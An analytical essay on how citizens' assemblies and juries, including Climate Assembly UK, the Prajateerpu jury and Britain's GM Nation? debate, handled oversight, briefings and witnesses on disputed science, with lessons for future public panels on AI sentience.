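# Managing expert evidence in citizens' assemblies on contested science, and what would carry over to panels on AI sentience

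## What has to be decided about evidence, and why disputed science makes it harder

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations, usually to a government or parliament. Organisers mostly pick members by lot, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age and education. Citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and consensus conferences are kinds of mini-public that differ mainly in size. In *Citizens' assemblies*, the Institute for Government counted 89 assemblies and 231 juries since 1986 in an OECD database. The average assembly had 85 members, met on nine days over 17 weeks and cost about £758,000. The average jury had 46 members, met on five days and cost about £84,000, though not every organiser reported a cost.

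Members first learn about the subject by studying briefing material, which can include films and slides, and by hearing and questioning witnesses. They then discuss the evidence in small groups before voting, drafting recommendations, or both. *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK* (Elstub, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) describes good discussion as the kind in which people give reasons for what they want and listen to other people's reasons with an open mind. Members have to get many of those reasons from the learning phase, because most arrive with few of their own. At the start of that assembly, only 9.5% of members thought they knew a lot or a great deal about climate change, even though it is widely discussed. Whoever controls the learning phase therefore has a good deal of influence over the result.

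Several parties share that control. The commissioner orders and pays for the mini-public, and normally sets the question and receives the answer. For instance, Britain's data regulator, the ICO, will draw on a citizens' jury on neurotechnology when it writes guidance for firms that handle brain data. The jurors' conversations ranged well beyond the regulator's remit, according to Nesta, a British innovation charity. The organiser designs and runs the event. The polling company Ipsos organised a recent panel on what net zero would mean for households, and the Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government, was a commissioner, according to URSUS Consulting's *Evaluation of a citizens panel for an accessible and affordable household vision* (2025). Facilitators sit with the members, keep the discussion fair and stay out of the argument.

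An oversight group consists of people outside the organising team who check that the process and its evidence are fair. An expert advisory group consists of specialists who help the organisers plan the programme, suggest witnesses or check briefings. A witness is anyone the organisers invite to give evidence to the panel, whether a specialist, an advocate or a person with direct experience.

The names of groups and roles are a poor guide to who does which of these things, so anyone judging such a scheme should ask who drafts, who can object and who has the last word. In DemocracyNext's *Assembly governance template*, one group approves the information kit and the list of experts a month or two before the first meeting, while a separate "content group" builds the information base. In *Scotland's Climate Assembly*, the Scottish Government set out a plan with a secretariat, a stewarding group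 and two conveners, but made a further set of people, the evidence leads, responsible for designing and balancing the evidence.

### The jobs, and how one assembly did them

Evidence stewardship is the work of choosing, checking, presenting and correcting the evidence that a mini-public hears. It comes down to seven jobs, roughly in this order:

1. Appoint the people who will oversee the evidence, and settle what they can block.
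2. Describe the state of knowledge, including what specialists dispute and what nobody knows.
3. Write the briefing material.
4. Choose the witnesses and tell each of them what to cover.
5. Divide the time among topics and witnesses, and between talks and questions.
6. Handle errors and complaints.
7. Record dissent, among the specialists as well as among the members.

Climate Assembly UK did most of these jobs under favourable conditions. Six House of Commons select committees commissioned it to consider how the UK should meet its target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Its 108 members met over six weekends between January and May 2020, first in a Birmingham hotel and then, once Covid-19 arrived, online. Involve, a charity specialising in public participation, organised the assembly.

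Involve approached four Expert Leads before it bid for the Climate Assembly UK contract, and Parliament approved them when it awarded the work. They were Chris Stark, who ran the Committee on Climate Change, and three professors, Jim Watson, Lorraine Whitmarsh and Rebecca Willis. They drafted the assembly's structure, wrote a brief for each speaker's slot and suggested speakers. Two panels then gave feedback. The Advisory Panel, the nearest thing to an oversight group, met four times and commented on every part of the plans. Its 19 members came from across the political range and included Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress, the Confederation of British Industry, the National Farmers' Union and the free-market Adam Smith Institute. The Academic Panel, made up of 12 university researchers, reviewed the written briefings, each member within their own specialism.

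Climate Assembly UK's own list of roles gave the last word to Parliament's staff, who put together balanced evidence for MPs as their ordinary job, rather than to either panel. According to a footnote in the assembly's report, *The path to net zero*, a parliamentary specialist drew up the first list of names for both panels. The Expert Leads then helped to settle the membership, so they had some say in who would check their drafts.

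Forty-seven speakers, including the Expert Leads, gave presentations. The organisers asked some to be "informants", who had to cover the range of views and evidence on a topic, and others to be "advocates", who gave their own view or their organisation's. The organisers told the members which role each speaker had. Before each presentation, the Expert Leads checked it against its brief. The first Saturday's programme separated science from ethics quite neatly, with four informants on climate change in the morning and five advocates on the ethics of reaching net zero in the afternoon. Two weeks later, the members heard a talk on how to weigh evidence that seems contradictory.

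Time was short, so the organisers split the members into three topic groups, and those who studied travel heard little of the evidence on food or home heating. Elstub and colleagues thought four weekends was too little time for so large a subject, and one member told them in an interview that many people seemed to end the day "very confused".

Climate Assembly UK recorded dissent among its members. After the first weekend they voted by secret ballot, and the organisers wrote down their reasons as well as the totals. It describes no procedure for handling errors or complaints, and its formal checks came before the speakers spoke. At the end, 78% of members agreed that the information had been fair and balanced between viewpoints, 16% were unsure and 6% disagreed. Agreement was fairly high, but it was the lowest for any of the nine statements about the assembly in the published results.

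The checks relied on a scientific consensus that already existed. A member of the Academic Panel who doubted a sentence in a briefing could compare it with climate science that nearly every colleague accepted. The law had already fixed the target, so nobody asked the assembly members to decide whether the climate was changing. Some members were loud, self-declared climate sceptics, and some of them tried to win over their neighbours, but the organisers did not have to settle that argument.

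The assembly drew complaints despite the scientific consensus. Pile (2021), in *The UK Climate Assembly*, a pamphlet from the Global Warming Policy Forum, which campaigns against climate policies, claimed that the assembly's speakers and sessions were biased. Critics can say this of almost any assembly, and the best protection is a public record. The organisers did well to publish the talks, transcripts, briefings and Advisory Panel minutes.

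Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, makes a narrower objection that is harder to answer, which is that experts drew up the shortlists of policies on which the members voted. The Green Party had a plan that combined a carbon tax of £500 per tonne by 2030 with a universal basic income, and as far as Birch could tell nobody put it to the assembly. Other options were so broad that voting for them settled little. Ninety-nine per cent of members supported forests and better forest management, at a time when the Conservatives were promising 30 million new trees a year and Labour 100 million. The organisers prepared the options because time was short and the members needed packages that added up to net zero. Even so, checking that every briefing is accurate will not reveal that the list of options is too short.

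### Facts, methods and values

Contested science means a question on which qualified specialists disagree about the facts, the methods for finding them, or what counts as relevant evidence. Disputes over values often accompany these disagreements and can be hard to identify.

Whether fish feel pain is a disputed question of fact. Birch thinks the evidence that they are sentient is strong. Other researchers argue that a fish on a hook may feel nothing, and some animal welfare scientists call these doubters "sentience deniers", a label Birch finds too divisive for a matter of real uncertainty. A briefing can set out both positions, but its writer has no agreed answer to check them against. Simpler factual claims can also be disputed. On Oxford University Press's blog, in *Overconfidence about sentience is everywhere—and it's dangerous* (2024), Birch wrote that until the 1980s surgeons routinely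 operated on newborn babies without anaesthesia. A reader who said he had qualified as a surgeon in 1966 and had operated on newborns replied that this was quite untrue, except for circumcision. One man's memory does not refute a general claim, but an organiser may have to answer a complaint like this by the next morning. Hospital records could in principle settle that dispute, but there is no comparable evidence to settle whether fish feel pain.

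In a dispute over methods, the two sides disagree about what would count as an answer. A major 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others starts from the claim that science can assess consciousness in AI, because science can study consciousness and its findings apply to AI. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) also relies on science, holding that only scientific evidence should decide whether an AI is conscious, but it concludes that nobody is entitled to a verdict either way. A briefing that lists the signs of consciousness to look for in a machine therefore favours Butlin and Long's position. The wording of the question can also prejudge the issue. Evans and Plows recount in *Discriminating Citizens* that some critics of *GM Nation?*, the 2003 British public debate on genetically modified crops, thought its terms of reference were too restrictive before discussion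 of the crops had begun.

A dispute over values can go unnoticed in technical advice. In March 2020 epidemiologists pressed the British government to close schools, and one paper called a strategy that included closures "the only viable strategy at the current time". Birch argues that the advice contained a judgement that the harm to children weighed less than the danger of running out of intensive care beds, and that no democratic process had examined this judgement. He calls this the "tyranny of expert values", though he does not argue that the epidemiologists were wrong. A fact-checker could have confirmed every number in the advice without examining the judgement.

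### When the checkers belong to the dispute

In *Generative learning*, Involve sets the standard that evidence for citizens' assemblies should be balanced, accurate and comprehensive. Organisers sometimes appoint an Expert Lead to help meet this standard. The lead should be well respected for both knowledge and impartiality, but there may be no such person in a divided field.

Specialists check a sentence for accuracy by comparing it with what their field accepts. If the field is split, they will tend to compare it with what their own side accepts, perhaps without noticing, and a correction that looks routine to one side looks to the other like an edit that favours its opponents. Balance is harder to judge than accuracy, because somebody has to decide how much room each view deserves. Equal time makes a view that few specialists hold seem better supported than it is, while dividing time by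 level of support requires counting each view's supporters, and people will then dispute who should be counted.

Even a rule meant to be inclusive can favour one theory. Lakhany makes this objection to Birch, who accepts as reasonable the view that all living things are conscious but then excludes plants by requiring a kind of evidence that the view treats as irrelevant. Accepting the view on its own terms would make the test include everything alive, but requiring scientific evidence means choosing a theory. An organiser who must choose among nine schools of thought for six speaking slots faces much the same problem.

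Evans and Plows defend a careful version of the idea that experts should handle the facts and the public the values. They want the technical debate open to anyone with relevant experience, including activists without scientific credentials, and they want citizens to make the political choice. They also think ordinary people can notice inconsistencies and vested interests without much grasp of the science. That skill would help a panel assess a witness with a commercial interest, but it would not help the panel decide which theory of pain is right. Facts and values are also hard to separate, because, as *Sentience and society*, a peer-reviewed reply to Birch, points out, values that have nothing to do with evidence are present in the science too. For example, how much proof of pain is enough depends partly on whether one would rather risk seeing pain where there is none or missing pain that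 is there.

Checkers from outside the field would have no side to defend, but they would miss errors that a specialist would catch. Parliament's officials could approve the climate evidence with some confidence because the specialists who advised them mostly agreed on the science. A survey of the assembly's members cannot replace a trusted check either. The 78% who found the information balanced were judging what they had heard, and people seldom notice that a witness is missing.

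A panel on AI sentience would face all these difficulties at once. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, and specialists disagree about whether an AI system could have it and how to find out. The case for such panels rests mostly on values. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that knowingly risks creating artificial sentience. That might mean giving up large economic gains to spare beings that may never feel anything, and Birch sees no common scale for comparing the two. Birch would have specialists judge whether sentience is a realistic possibility and a citizens' panel judge which precautions fit the risk. He argues that elected politicians have little reason to attend to beings without votes, and that expert committees are prone to groupthink. He used to worry about "expertise laundering", in which experts get their own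 opinions back as the will of the people. His view changed when he answered questions at public dialogues on genome editing in 2021 and 2022 and saw participants defer to the experts on the science but disagree freely with them about values. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (Bales and Gabriel, 2026) also gives public deliberation a central place, but because people who never agree about AI consciousness might still agree on some policies. Both arguments explain why the public should be involved, but not who would write the briefing. Organisers have had to settle that in deliberations on genetically modified crops, nuclear waste and abortion, where experts or values were divided. The question is which of their arrangements would still work when specialists cannot agree whether there is anyone to protect.

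## Appointing an oversight group: lessons from juries and consensus conferences on GM crops

Someone has to appoint the oversight group before any evidence is gathered. The commissioner or the organiser can do it, or each interested side can nominate a member. An organiser that picks its own overseers is open to the complaint that they aren't independent, but a government department that commissions a panel may also have a stake in the answer. Nomination by the sides is harder to criticise, but someone still has to decide which sides to include, and a side that objects to the whole exercise can refuse to nominate anyone.

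An oversight group can be made up of neutral people or of people from opposing sides. A retired judge with no view on the subject may reassure the losing side. Opponents notice bias against their own side faster than any outsider, which is a reason to include them. The board that ran *GM Nation?* in Britain had members from both industry and campaign groups. But opponents can also bargain, each accepting the other's exaggerations in return for having its own accepted, and a view that neither side holds may then be left out of the programme.

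An oversight group that first meets on the opening morning can comment on a film but is unlikely to get it remade. Its rules should also state whether it can comment, veto a witness or a briefing, have an error corrected in front of the members, and publish its own opinion without the organiser's permission. Outsiders cannot see what a group has vetoed unless it also has the right to publish, and a group that can publish but has no veto may be able to complain about a mistake only after it happens.

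### The Prajateerpu jury

In 1999 the government of Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India with about 70 million people, published Vision 2020, a plan to end poverty by modernising the economy. For farming, this meant merging small farms, bringing in machinery and GM crops, and cutting the share of people who lived off the land from 70 to 40 per cent. The World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) were the main foreign donors. Small farmers had little or no say in the plan.

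Local organisations asked Michel Pimbert, an agricultural ecologist at the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED) in London, to help those farmers work out a vision of their own. Pimbert and Tom Wakeford, then at the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) in Sussex, worked with the University of Hyderabad, India's National Biodiversity Strategy and Action Plan, and a coalition of NGOs that promotes sustainable farming. In June 2001 they held a six-day citizens' jury on a farm, called Prajateerpu, Telugu for "people's verdict". Pimbert and Wakeford (2003) describe themselves in *Prajateerpu, power and knowledge* as active participants in the controversy.

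University researchers recruited 19 jurors. Eighteen were small or marginal farmers, thirteen of them women, and the other was a woman from a medium-sized town who took part as a consumer. Most were dalits, at the bottom of the caste system, or adivasis, who belong to indigenous communities. A draw from the electoral roll would have missed many of the poorest people, and parts of one district where two jurors lived had no roll at all. So the researchers asked community groups for names and interviewed farmers in their villages. They wanted people who were poor, open-minded and likely to speak up, with no close connection to NGOs or political parties. That last condition is hard to reconcile with recruiting through community groups, and *Prajateerpu* (Pimbert and Wakeford, 2002) reports that every juror had some involvement with a local group.

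As a briefing, the jurors watched three half-hour films, each set in Andhra Pradesh twenty years in the future. The first followed Vision 2020, the government's plan. The second showed organic farming for export, and the third showed communities growing food mainly for themselves and trading the surplus. All three films used the same newsreaders and covered the same five themes. Jurors could pick one future or combine parts of several. IIED, an organiser of the jury, did the research and worked closely with the director, so it was responsible for presenting both the government's plan and the two alternatives. A witness from the organic movement objected that the export film showed supermarkets dominating the trade, when farmers might export only their surplus.

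The organisers also chose the thirteen witnesses. They looked for people from government, industry, universities and civil society who had a record on the subject and could explain it without visual aids. Each spoke for up to 35 minutes and then took questions for up to 40. One witness, T. N. Prakash, coordinated a group within the National Biodiversity Strategy and Action Plan, which was also an organiser and funder. The World Bank, DFID and the International Trade Centre, which promotes exports from developing countries, did not take up their invitations. The Bank declined three days before the start, too late to find a replacement.

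The jurors heard more about GM crops than about any other subject, and none of them had known of GM crops before. If anything, the witnesses on this topic favoured the technology. Partha Dasgupta of the seed company Syngenta and M. V. Rao, an adviser to the state government, both praised rice engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Chengal Reddy, who led a federation of larger farmers, told the jurors to test the technology before deciding against it. Only Debashis Banerji, a molecular biologist, concentrated on the risks. When Rao claimed that GM crops would let farmers do without pesticides, one juror asked a facilitator why the pesticide companies would then allow them in.

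### Who oversaw it, and what they certified

Five people sat on the oversight panel. P. B. Sawant, a retired Supreme Court judge, chaired it. The other members were Paul ter Weel, a diplomat at the Dutch embassy who worked for the Dutch government's aid agency; Savitri, from the adivasi organisation Girijan Deepika; Y. D. Naidu, coordinator of the agricultural NGO AME; and Sandeep Chachra, a regional director of the charity ActionAid.

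Pimbert and Wakeford call this a broad spectrum of interests, and in class, caste and nationality it was. Their own lists of funders, recruiters and staff make the panel look less independent:

| Panel member | Connection to the process |
|---|---|
| P. B. Sawant | None listed |
| Paul ter Weel | His agency paid 65 per cent of the cost, and programmes it supported supplied names for the jury |
| Savitri | Her organisation supplied names for the jury |
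| Y. D. Naidu | His organisation supplied names for the jury |
| Sandeep Chachra | His charity employed one of the three facilitators |

ActionAid had also run an earlier jury on GM crops in Karnataka, which Wakeford coordinated and Pimbert evaluated. Four of the five panel members were assessing something their employers were involved in. None of this shows that any of them judged dishonestly, and the organisers deserve credit for printing the lists.

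The organisers offered panel seats to DFID and the India Tobacco Group, but neither accepted. They chose not to include "individuals opposed to democratic accountability of governments and corporations", who might have disrupted the panel. Organisers who decide whom that description fits can use it to exclude almost any opponent.

Pimbert and Wakeford seem to have credited the panel with more power in their later account. In 2002 they said its job was to monitor and evaluate the fairness and credibility of the process. In 2003 they wrote that it had had "absolute power" over methods, including the make-up of the jury and the balance of witnesses, but they gave no example of the panel overruling anyone. Two members read the film scripts beforehand, and during the hearings the panel shared its observations with the organisers every evening.

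At the end, the members spoke well of what they had seen. Asked whether the jurors were only repeating slogans, ter Weel said they were expressing their genuine feelings. Chachra found the witnesses' presentations balanced and fair, with one or two exceptions. Sawant was very happy that the farmers were all smallholders and had cornered the government's policymakers. The public read these judgements as quotations that the organisers had chosen for their own report.

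The jury rejected much of Vision 2020. It opposed moving people off the land, merging farms, contract farming, machinery that replaces labour, and GM crops, naming vitamin A rice and Bt cotton, which produces its own insecticide. It wanted self-reliance, community control over resources, healthy soils and farming that needs little cash. The jurors had some differences over priorities, particularly between farmers from the dry plains and those from the irrigated coast. Time was short, so the facilitators encouraged recommendations that most jurors could accept, and the verdict does not show who disagreed with what.

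### The quarrel with DFID

Pimbert and Wakeford launched their report in the British Parliament in March 2002, and one of the jurors, Anjamma, travelled from her village to present the verdict. Clare Short, the minister in charge of DFID, was invited but did not attend. Newspapers covered the story, and campaign groups asked DFID to redirect its aid to support the jury's vision. In May the head of DFID's India office complained to the directors of IIED and IDS that the report misrepresented the department's work, and DFID India accused the organisers of "gross misinformation".

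The two directors then opened an online forum on the methods. *Prajateerpu, power and knowledge* (Wakeford and Pimbert, 2004), the second part of their account, lists the criticisms posted there. Critics thought that the jurors were not selected rigorously, that the films were biased, that the authors and their partners were not independent, and that the result was advocacy rather than research. The head of DFID India set out the department's case in *Reflections on the e-forum and Prajateerpu report* (2003). He denied that DFID wholly endorsed highly industrialised farming, stressed the value it placed on consultation, and gave examples of projects in Andhra Pradesh that had directly benefited poor people.

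To defend the choice of jurors, Wakeford and Pimbert relied on the political sociologist John Gaventa. He had argued in the forum that researchers may select people deliberately if they do so openly, and that choosing poor farmers who are well placed to act suits research that aims at action. This is a good answer to the complaint that the jury was not a random sample, because a jury meant to give a voice to people whom a plan would displace does not have to resemble the whole state. It is a weaker answer to the charge of advocacy, because it implies that the hope of later action influenced who sat on the jury. Gaventa also wondered whether anyone would have worried about rigour if the jurors had backed the plan. Probably fewer people would have, but that does not show whether the films were fair.

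The organisers rejected their critics' standard of independence, holding that all research carries values and that their own were in the open. *Reflections on the e-forum on participatory processes for policy change*, Pimbert and Wakeford's reply to the forum, dismisses conventional notions of objectivity as redundant for judging this kind of work, yet counts the use of independent observers to check for bias among the most important lessons. It is hard to hold both positions, because observers can clear a film of bias only by a standard that the film's critics also accept.

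DFID had turned down places as both a witness and an overseer, so it could not fairly complain that nobody had put its case to the jurors. But it objected mainly to how its programmes were described in the report, which Pimbert and Wakeford wrote after the hearings had finished. In the last chapter, they wrote that donors might have to rethink their basic assumptions about aid. The panel's praise for the hearings could not show whether that chapter was accurate.

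DFID was also a poor judge of the matter, because it provided 60 to 70 per cent of IDS's funding and about 18 per cent of IIED's. IDS took the report out of its bookshop, while IIED kept it online despite a written request from DFID. In June 2002 the directors attached a disclaimer to electronic copies, which IIED removed that December and IDS a year later. According to Wakeford and Pimbert, the director of IDS also barred Wakeford from communicating with his colleagues there for part of summer 2002. openDemocracy's *Facilitation as creative bricolage* describes the organisers' defence as a creative campaign. A published ruling from the oversight panel would have been more credible to outsiders than a campaign by the people under attack.

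### Committees that plan the event themselves

Mali held a farmers' jury on GM crops in January 2006, which IIED again helped to design. Forty-five farmers from the cotton-growing region of Sikasso questioned witnesses from several countries and, like the jurors in Andhra Pradesh, rejected GM crops. An article in Participatory Learning and Action called the jury "an attempt to democratise" policy. The region's elected assembly hosted it, and a steering committee with members from government, research and farmers' organisations planned it. The elected host would have made it harder for critics to dismiss the verdict as the work of foreign campaigners. Local radio broadcast the hearings, so a listener who knew that a witness was wrong had a chance to object before the farmers voted. But neither the elected host nor the broadcasts amounted to a check on the evidence, and the host could have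 had its own reasons for wanting a particular answer.

Consensus conferences give the planning committee a larger role. About fifteen citizens prepare over a couple of weekends, question experts in public and write a report. Denmark, Canada and Australia each held one on GM food in March 1999, and *Publics at the Technology Table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compares them. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up, ran the Danish conference and had been holding such events since the 1980s. It usually appointed a planning committee of people with different views on the subject, who reviewed the briefing material and the list of possible experts before the public event. The University of Calgary organised the Canadian conference. In Australia, a consumers' association pressed for the conference and a museum ran it. Both countries were new to the format, so their committees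 had to win trust for a single event without the support of a permanent institution.

A committee of this kind can remove a name or a paragraph before any citizen sees it, which is much more than the Prajateerpu panel is known to have done. But it is badly placed to certify the evidence afterwards because it helped choose it, so an organiser who wants the evidence both screened and certified needs two separate groups.

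### What oversight prevented, and what it only witnessed

Pimbert and Wakeford thought that the respected people on their panel had helped to prevent accusations that the organisers had engineered the "right" result. But DFID complained less than two months after the launch, and the critics in the forum then questioned the jury, the films and the authors' independence. The panel may have deterred some critics, but it did not prevent accusations of bias.

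The oversight panel caught some faults. On the first day Naidu complained that the facilitators were "a bit too present", and they stepped back. In response to reviews by the panel and the facilitators, the organisers also gave the more fluent Telugu speakers the lead and replaced a fixed microphone that had made the questioning stiff. These changes helped people talk to each other. The two members who read the film scripts could have changed the evidence itself, but Pimbert and Wakeford record no changes by them, and Naidu still thought the finished films "a bit of a caricature at times".

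Other problems arose in front of the panel. When a juror asked Akbal Rao, a senior agriculture official, about deaths from pesticides, he replied that the matter was in the hands of God. Some jurors were so offended that they asked no more questions that day. Rao also listed AIDS among the diseases that a change in diet had brought. Pimbert and Wakeford cite this as testimony that could have misled the jurors, but they describe no correction. Banerji told the jurors that within two years American bollworms had become resistant to every form of the toxin in Bt cotton, a sweeping claim that a cotton specialist could have checked overnight. The organisers relied on witnesses to contradict one another. That worked for some claims about GM crops, but it depends on a later witness happening to know the answer.

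The panel also had the wrong mix of members to protect the process from the criticism it received. They differed in background, but DFID, the state government or a seed company would not have seen any of them as an ally. A mixed panel mainly protects a process from criticism by people who see an ally on it. A panel on AI sentience could include a judge, an engineer and a bishop and still have nobody who thinks that a machine cannot feel. The organisers of Prajateerpu deliberately gave seats to people they called "stake-less", whom economic and social forces had pushed aside. An AI system whose sentience was in question could not take such a seat, so somebody would have to speak for its possible interests without knowing whether it had any.

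On a divided subject, it is probably safer to have opposed specialists review the evidence in advance and a small neutral group, not appointed by the organiser, rule on what they cannot settle. Prajateerpu had a neutral chair but nobody from the other side, so it does not test this arrangement. The neutral group should also hear complaints about the final report, since the worst of the trouble in 2002 started with the report.

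One way to test whether an oversight group has real power is to ask the organiser for a decision the group reversed, and the date. If the only examples concern microphones and seating, the group was advising only on logistics. It is also a bad sign if members first saw the briefing after it had gone to the printer, or if nobody wrote down their powers before the event and later descriptions made those powers sound greater. Members' employers matter too, particularly if those employers paid for the event, recruited its participants or supplied its staff.

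An oversight group with some independence publishes its own assessment, including the parts the organiser would rather leave out, while a weak one is only quoted in someone else's report. An independent group can also tell the citizens directly that a witness has made a mistake. If an important critic declines a seat and the organiser neither finds someone else with the same view nor tells the citizens whose case is missing, the overseers either did not notice the gap or could not get anyone to fill it.

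## Writing the briefing: the British public debate on GM crops

The British debate of 2003, *GM Nation?*, had a board with members from both sides in place before anyone drafted the briefing, which the Prajateerpu jury did not. The briefing had to explain a dispute that specialists had not settled, and an independent team studied how the public received it.

Anybody could take part in the debate for six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July, by walking into a public meeting, visiting the website or filling in a feedback form. Unlike in a citizens' assembly, the organisers did not choose these people by lot, give them a common programme of witnesses or ask them to agree on recommendations. They also ran ten closed discussion groups for 77 people recruited to reflect a cross-section of the population. The case is therefore good evidence of how a briefing on disputed science comes to be written and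 what an interested audience thinks of it, but poor evidence of what assembly members would do with the same booklet over several days of study. Even the closed groups, which come nearest to that, met only twice.

### A board with both sides on it

By the late 1990s GM food was controversial in Britain. A shipment of unlabelled GM soya had caused a row, scientists had quarrelled in public over whether GM potatoes harmed rats, and the BSE crisis had made people distrust official assurances about food. In 1998 the government began farm-scale trials to find out how growing certain GM crops affected wildlife, and campaigners attacked the fields. The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission (AEBC), an advisory body with members from different sides of the argument, recommended a public debate before any decision on commercial growing. In July 2002 Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible,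 announced a three-part programme consisting of the debate, a review of the science and a study of the economics.

According to *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), an independent Steering Board of AEBC members and some co-opted outsiders oversaw the debate. The Central Office of Information, an arm's-length government agency, was the main contractor and did much of the daily work.

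Professor Malcolm Grant chaired the Board. One of its members, Clare Devereux, directed the Five Year Freeze, which campaigned for a moratorium on GM crops. On the day the results came out, her organisation told the government in a press release to act on them. A campaign group would be expected to do this, but it gave anyone who disliked the results an easy objection.

The Board had little money. Before the debate began, government advisers called the £250,000 on offer "derisory", according to The Scientist's *Public debate or PR stunt?*. In the Open University programme *GM*, Grant recalls that the Board got the budget doubled and the timetable extended, but still "ran the debate on empty the whole time". Michael Meacher, an environment minister until 2003, says in the same programme that the government kept the exercise cheap because it did not want too many people to join in.

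### From workshops to a booklet

Beckett's terms of reference required the organisers to find out what the public wanted to know and to base the information on that. In November 2002 they held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, each lasting about three hours. Eight were for people with no involvement in the issue and one for people already active in it. Attar (2012), in *A Critical Discourse Analysis of the 'GM Nation?' public debate*, reports that the facilitators used games, storytelling and a cartoonist to draw out how people thought about GM. From these conversations they identified six themes: food, choice, the need for information, uncertainty and trust, the aims and direction of the technology, and ethics.

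Starting from the public's questions was a sound decision because it reduced the risk that specialists alone would set the agenda, which was Birch's complaint about the policy options at Climate Assembly UK. But people cannot ask about a problem they have never heard of, so specialists still need a chance to add questions of their own.

Subcontractors then wrote the material, which had to combine fairly well-established findings with political and ethical considerations. They were asked for "objective" information but also advised to include "opposing views", because people often come across information that way in real life, and the two requests were hard to reconcile. Readers may therefore find the layout familiar, but that doesn't give us reason to think it helps them judge who is right.

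They produced a video, a glossy 48-page workbook and a CD-ROM. In the video, members of the public, scientists and farmers discussed the usual arguments among themselves. The workbook and CD-ROM listed questions about GM, its regulation and its possible effects, each followed by a paragraph or two of "views for" and "views against".

Attar mentions no names or references beside the views when describing this layout. Labels like these show which side a claim helps, but to judge the claim, readers would also need to know who made it, whether that person stood to gain, and whether it rested on field trials or a guess. Without that information, a well-tested finding and a hunch can take up the same space and look equally solid.

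Participants wanted to be better informed, particularly about facts "accepted by all organizations and interests", according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. Two columns of opposing views could not provide such facts, because they had no place for points on which both sides agreed.

Many participants may hardly have looked at the material anyway. At the six national launch meetings, the organisers played the video in the background while people arrived. They provided booklets but no time to read them. Participants went straight into small groups, which elected their own moderators and discussed whatever they liked. At the local meetings, people generally found the video dull and mostly ignored it.

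The organisers also had competition from GeneWatch, a pressure group critical of GM, which wrote six information sheets of its own on the issues it considered most important. GMWatch, a website that opposes GM crops, announced the sheets in *Have your say in the UK's GM debate*. A public relations executive from the seed company Monsanto, the American agriculture attaché and GeneWatch's Sue Mayer attended the Birmingham launch, according to a news story reproduced in GMWatch's *UK GM debate*. An assembly's organisers can at least make sure that every member starts with the same briefing.

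### The science review arrived too late

The GM Science Review, guided by the government's chief scientist, assessed the scientific evidence, while the economic study looked at costs and benefits. The Steering Board aimed to inform both and, where appropriate, to use their results. But the two studies and the public debate ran in parallel. The government published the studies in July 2003, as the journalist Michael McCarthy reported, and the debate closed on 18 July. The results of the farm-scale trials were not due until October.

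The National Consumer Council, a publicly funded consumer body, told MPs that the short timetable had prevented the organisers from using the two reviews to inform the debate. In its memorandum, reproduced in GMWatch's *GM debate results due/Public still have no appetite for GM food* (2003), the Council called this a major shortcoming, especially because information from the Food Standards Agency was already controversial. It also pointed out that the government's guidance allowed three months for a consultation, twice as long as the public had.

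The people writing the workbook therefore had no finished official review to check claims against. That probably made two columns of opposing views more attractive, since a writer can fill them without deciding which view is right. Ministers were better placed than the public because they could read the debate's report alongside the science review and the cost study. Beckett promised to do so when the report came out in September, according to FarmingUK's *Margaret Becket responds to GM Nation? report*.

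An organiser could avoid this by finishing the evidence review before anyone writes the briefing. If a political deadline makes that impossible, the organiser could instead delay one meeting until the review is published. The closed groups met twice, two weeks apart, so delaying the second meeting would have let at least 77 people discuss the review's findings.

*Citizen engagement processes as information systems* (2007), which takes *GM Nation?* as its example, proposes judging such exercises partly by how effectively they use sources of knowledge. A debate that closes just as its evidence reviews are published would do badly by that standard.

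### What the evaluators found

The evaluators were Tom Horlick-Jones, Gene Rowe, Nick Pidgeon and colleagues, from Cardiff University, the University of East Anglia and the Institute of Food Research. The Steering Board could not afford an evaluation, so it did not pay them. They also joined late and received the Board's list of objectives only after the first workshop, which made it harder to agree what would count as success.

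They used three sets of criteria. The first was the Board's objectives. The second came from the participants, whom they asked what was good and bad about the launch meetings. The third was a list Rowe had published earlier with Lynn Frewer, which includes whether participants are representative, whether the process is independent and open, whether it starts early enough to influence policy, and whether people have the information and time they need. The team observed meetings, interviewed Board members, followed the media, handed out questionnaires and commissioned a national opinion survey that repeated the debate's questions.

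| Part of the debate | Numbers taking part |
|---|---|
| Six national launch meetings | About 1,000 people |
| All open meetings, about 670 in total | About 20,000 people (estimate) |
| Website | More than 24,000 visitors |
| Feedback forms | 36,553 |
| Ten closed groups | 77 people |

The best evidence about the briefing comes from the launch meetings. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises*, report that 620 people completed a short questionnaire on the day and 420 returned a longer one from home. Participants trusted the organisers more than the material. Sixty-one per cent agreed that the people running the event were not promoting a particular view of GM, but only 42 per cent agreed that the information was fair and balanced, and 33 per cent disagreed. Half said the event had not given them all the information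 they wanted, and two-thirds did not think it had covered all the relevant issues. Only 30 per cent thought there was too much information to assess, so shortening the booklet would not have addressed the main complaint.

At Climate Assembly UK, 78 per cent of members agreed with a similar statement about fairness and balance. The booklet is probably not the only reason for the difference. Two-thirds of those who answered at the launch meetings had a degree, against about a fifth of the adult population, and many had come because they already cared about GM. Such people may see a balanced text as slanted against them. Respondents also had no time to read the booklet at the meeting, although some may have read it at home before answering the longer questionnaire.

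Self-selection also affected the results. Just over half of the people who returned forms wanted no GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. According to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), the evaluators concluded that the debate had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling. People in the closed groups also opposed early commercial growing, but they were less certain and preferred delay to a permanent ban. Over their two weeks of reading and discussion, they became more convinced of some benefits, particularly in medicine, and more worried about the risks. They had the official booklet and CD-ROM but also collected newspaper cuttings and web pages, so nobody can tell how much of the change the briefing caused.

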